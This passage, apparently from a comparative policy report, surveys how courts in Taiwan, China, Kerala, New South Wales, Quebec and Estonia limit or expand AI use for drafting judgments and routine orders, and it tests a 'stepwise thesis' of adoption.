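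Taiwan tried to go straight to drafting criminal judgments with AI and then stopped. In August 2023 the Judicial Yuan, which runs the island's courts, presented a program it had developed with Chunghwa Telecom. Wu and Chung reported in *Courts to trial AI to draft rulings* that the developers had trained it on rulings from 1996 to 2021 and that a trial run was weeks away. The program was meant to save judges writing time, according to Winkler Partners' *Taiwan Courts to Introduce AI-Assisted Judgment Drafting*.

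The Judicial Reform Foundation, a campaign group, set out its doubts at a press conference in September. On 6 October, 40 days after its official announcement, the Judicial Yuan said it was drawing up guidelines and would carefully assess when to launch. *The Limits of Generative AI in the Drafting of Judicial Documents*, a Taiwanese master's thesis (Liu, 2026), records that the Judicial Yuan suspended the system.

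The pause on judgments seems to have continued. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, reported in August 2026 that the Judicial Yuan's guidelines limit AI to finding material, summarising it and improving workflow. Judges must weigh the evidence, find the facts, apply the law and choose the sentence themselves.

Drafting has continued for less sensitive documents. In June 2026 the Taichung District Court described offline tools that a neighbouring court in Nantou had built. Some already produce mediation records and remove names from documents. Others, still in testing, help to draft routine papers for enforcing debts, such as orders that change or lift the seizure of someone's wages or bank deposits. A mistake in even a routine order of this kind could leave a family short of money for a month.

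Taiwan's courts now fit the stepwise thesis much better, but only because critics objected when the Judicial Yuan tried to skip ahead. Even so, recommendations came before drafting there too. In February 2023, six months before it presented the drafting program, the Judicial Yuan announced an AI system that gives information on sentencing (cited in Liu).

China plans to roll out Shenzhen's AI functions to courts nationwide, although a recent survey cited by 第一财经 found that fewer than one in five Chinese internet users were willing to trust LLMs in the justice system.

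In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, an Indian state, issued a policy that bars judges and staff in its trial courts from using AI to reach findings, grant relief or decide cases. The policy lets them use approved tools for limited purposes and requires people to check the results. The ban set a limit in advance and didn't withdraw anything that courts were officially using. Four months later the High Court expanded AI use within that limit by telling trial courts to record witness testimony with a speech-to-text tool.

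The Kerala policy still appears to be in force, but national rules could eventually replace it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary* (Mehta and Nayak, 2026) discusses draft AI regulations and a move from experiments by individual institutions to a national framework.

New South Wales is stricter than Kerala about judges writing with AI. Its guidelines bar judges from using generative AI to formulate reasons, analyse evidence, or edit or proofread a draft judgment, according to Thomson Reuters' *How are courts adopting AI in the Asia Pacific region?*. Quebec's courts also keep AI away from facts and reasons, but they expressly allow judges to use it to correct their own text. The two systems therefore disagree about whether AI proofreading is safe, though the stepwise thesis would put proofreading among the first tasks courts hand to AI.

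Estonia is the only country in the table whose courts have cut back on orders without a hearing. ERR News reported that they stopped processing payday loan claims in the fast procedure. Lauri suggests that more software could be part of the solution. The slides describe AI that checks documents before they reach a judge, including whether a consumer lender met its duty to lend responsibly, a question judges thought the fast procedure couldn't handle. It is unclear from the slides whether this AI is already in use.
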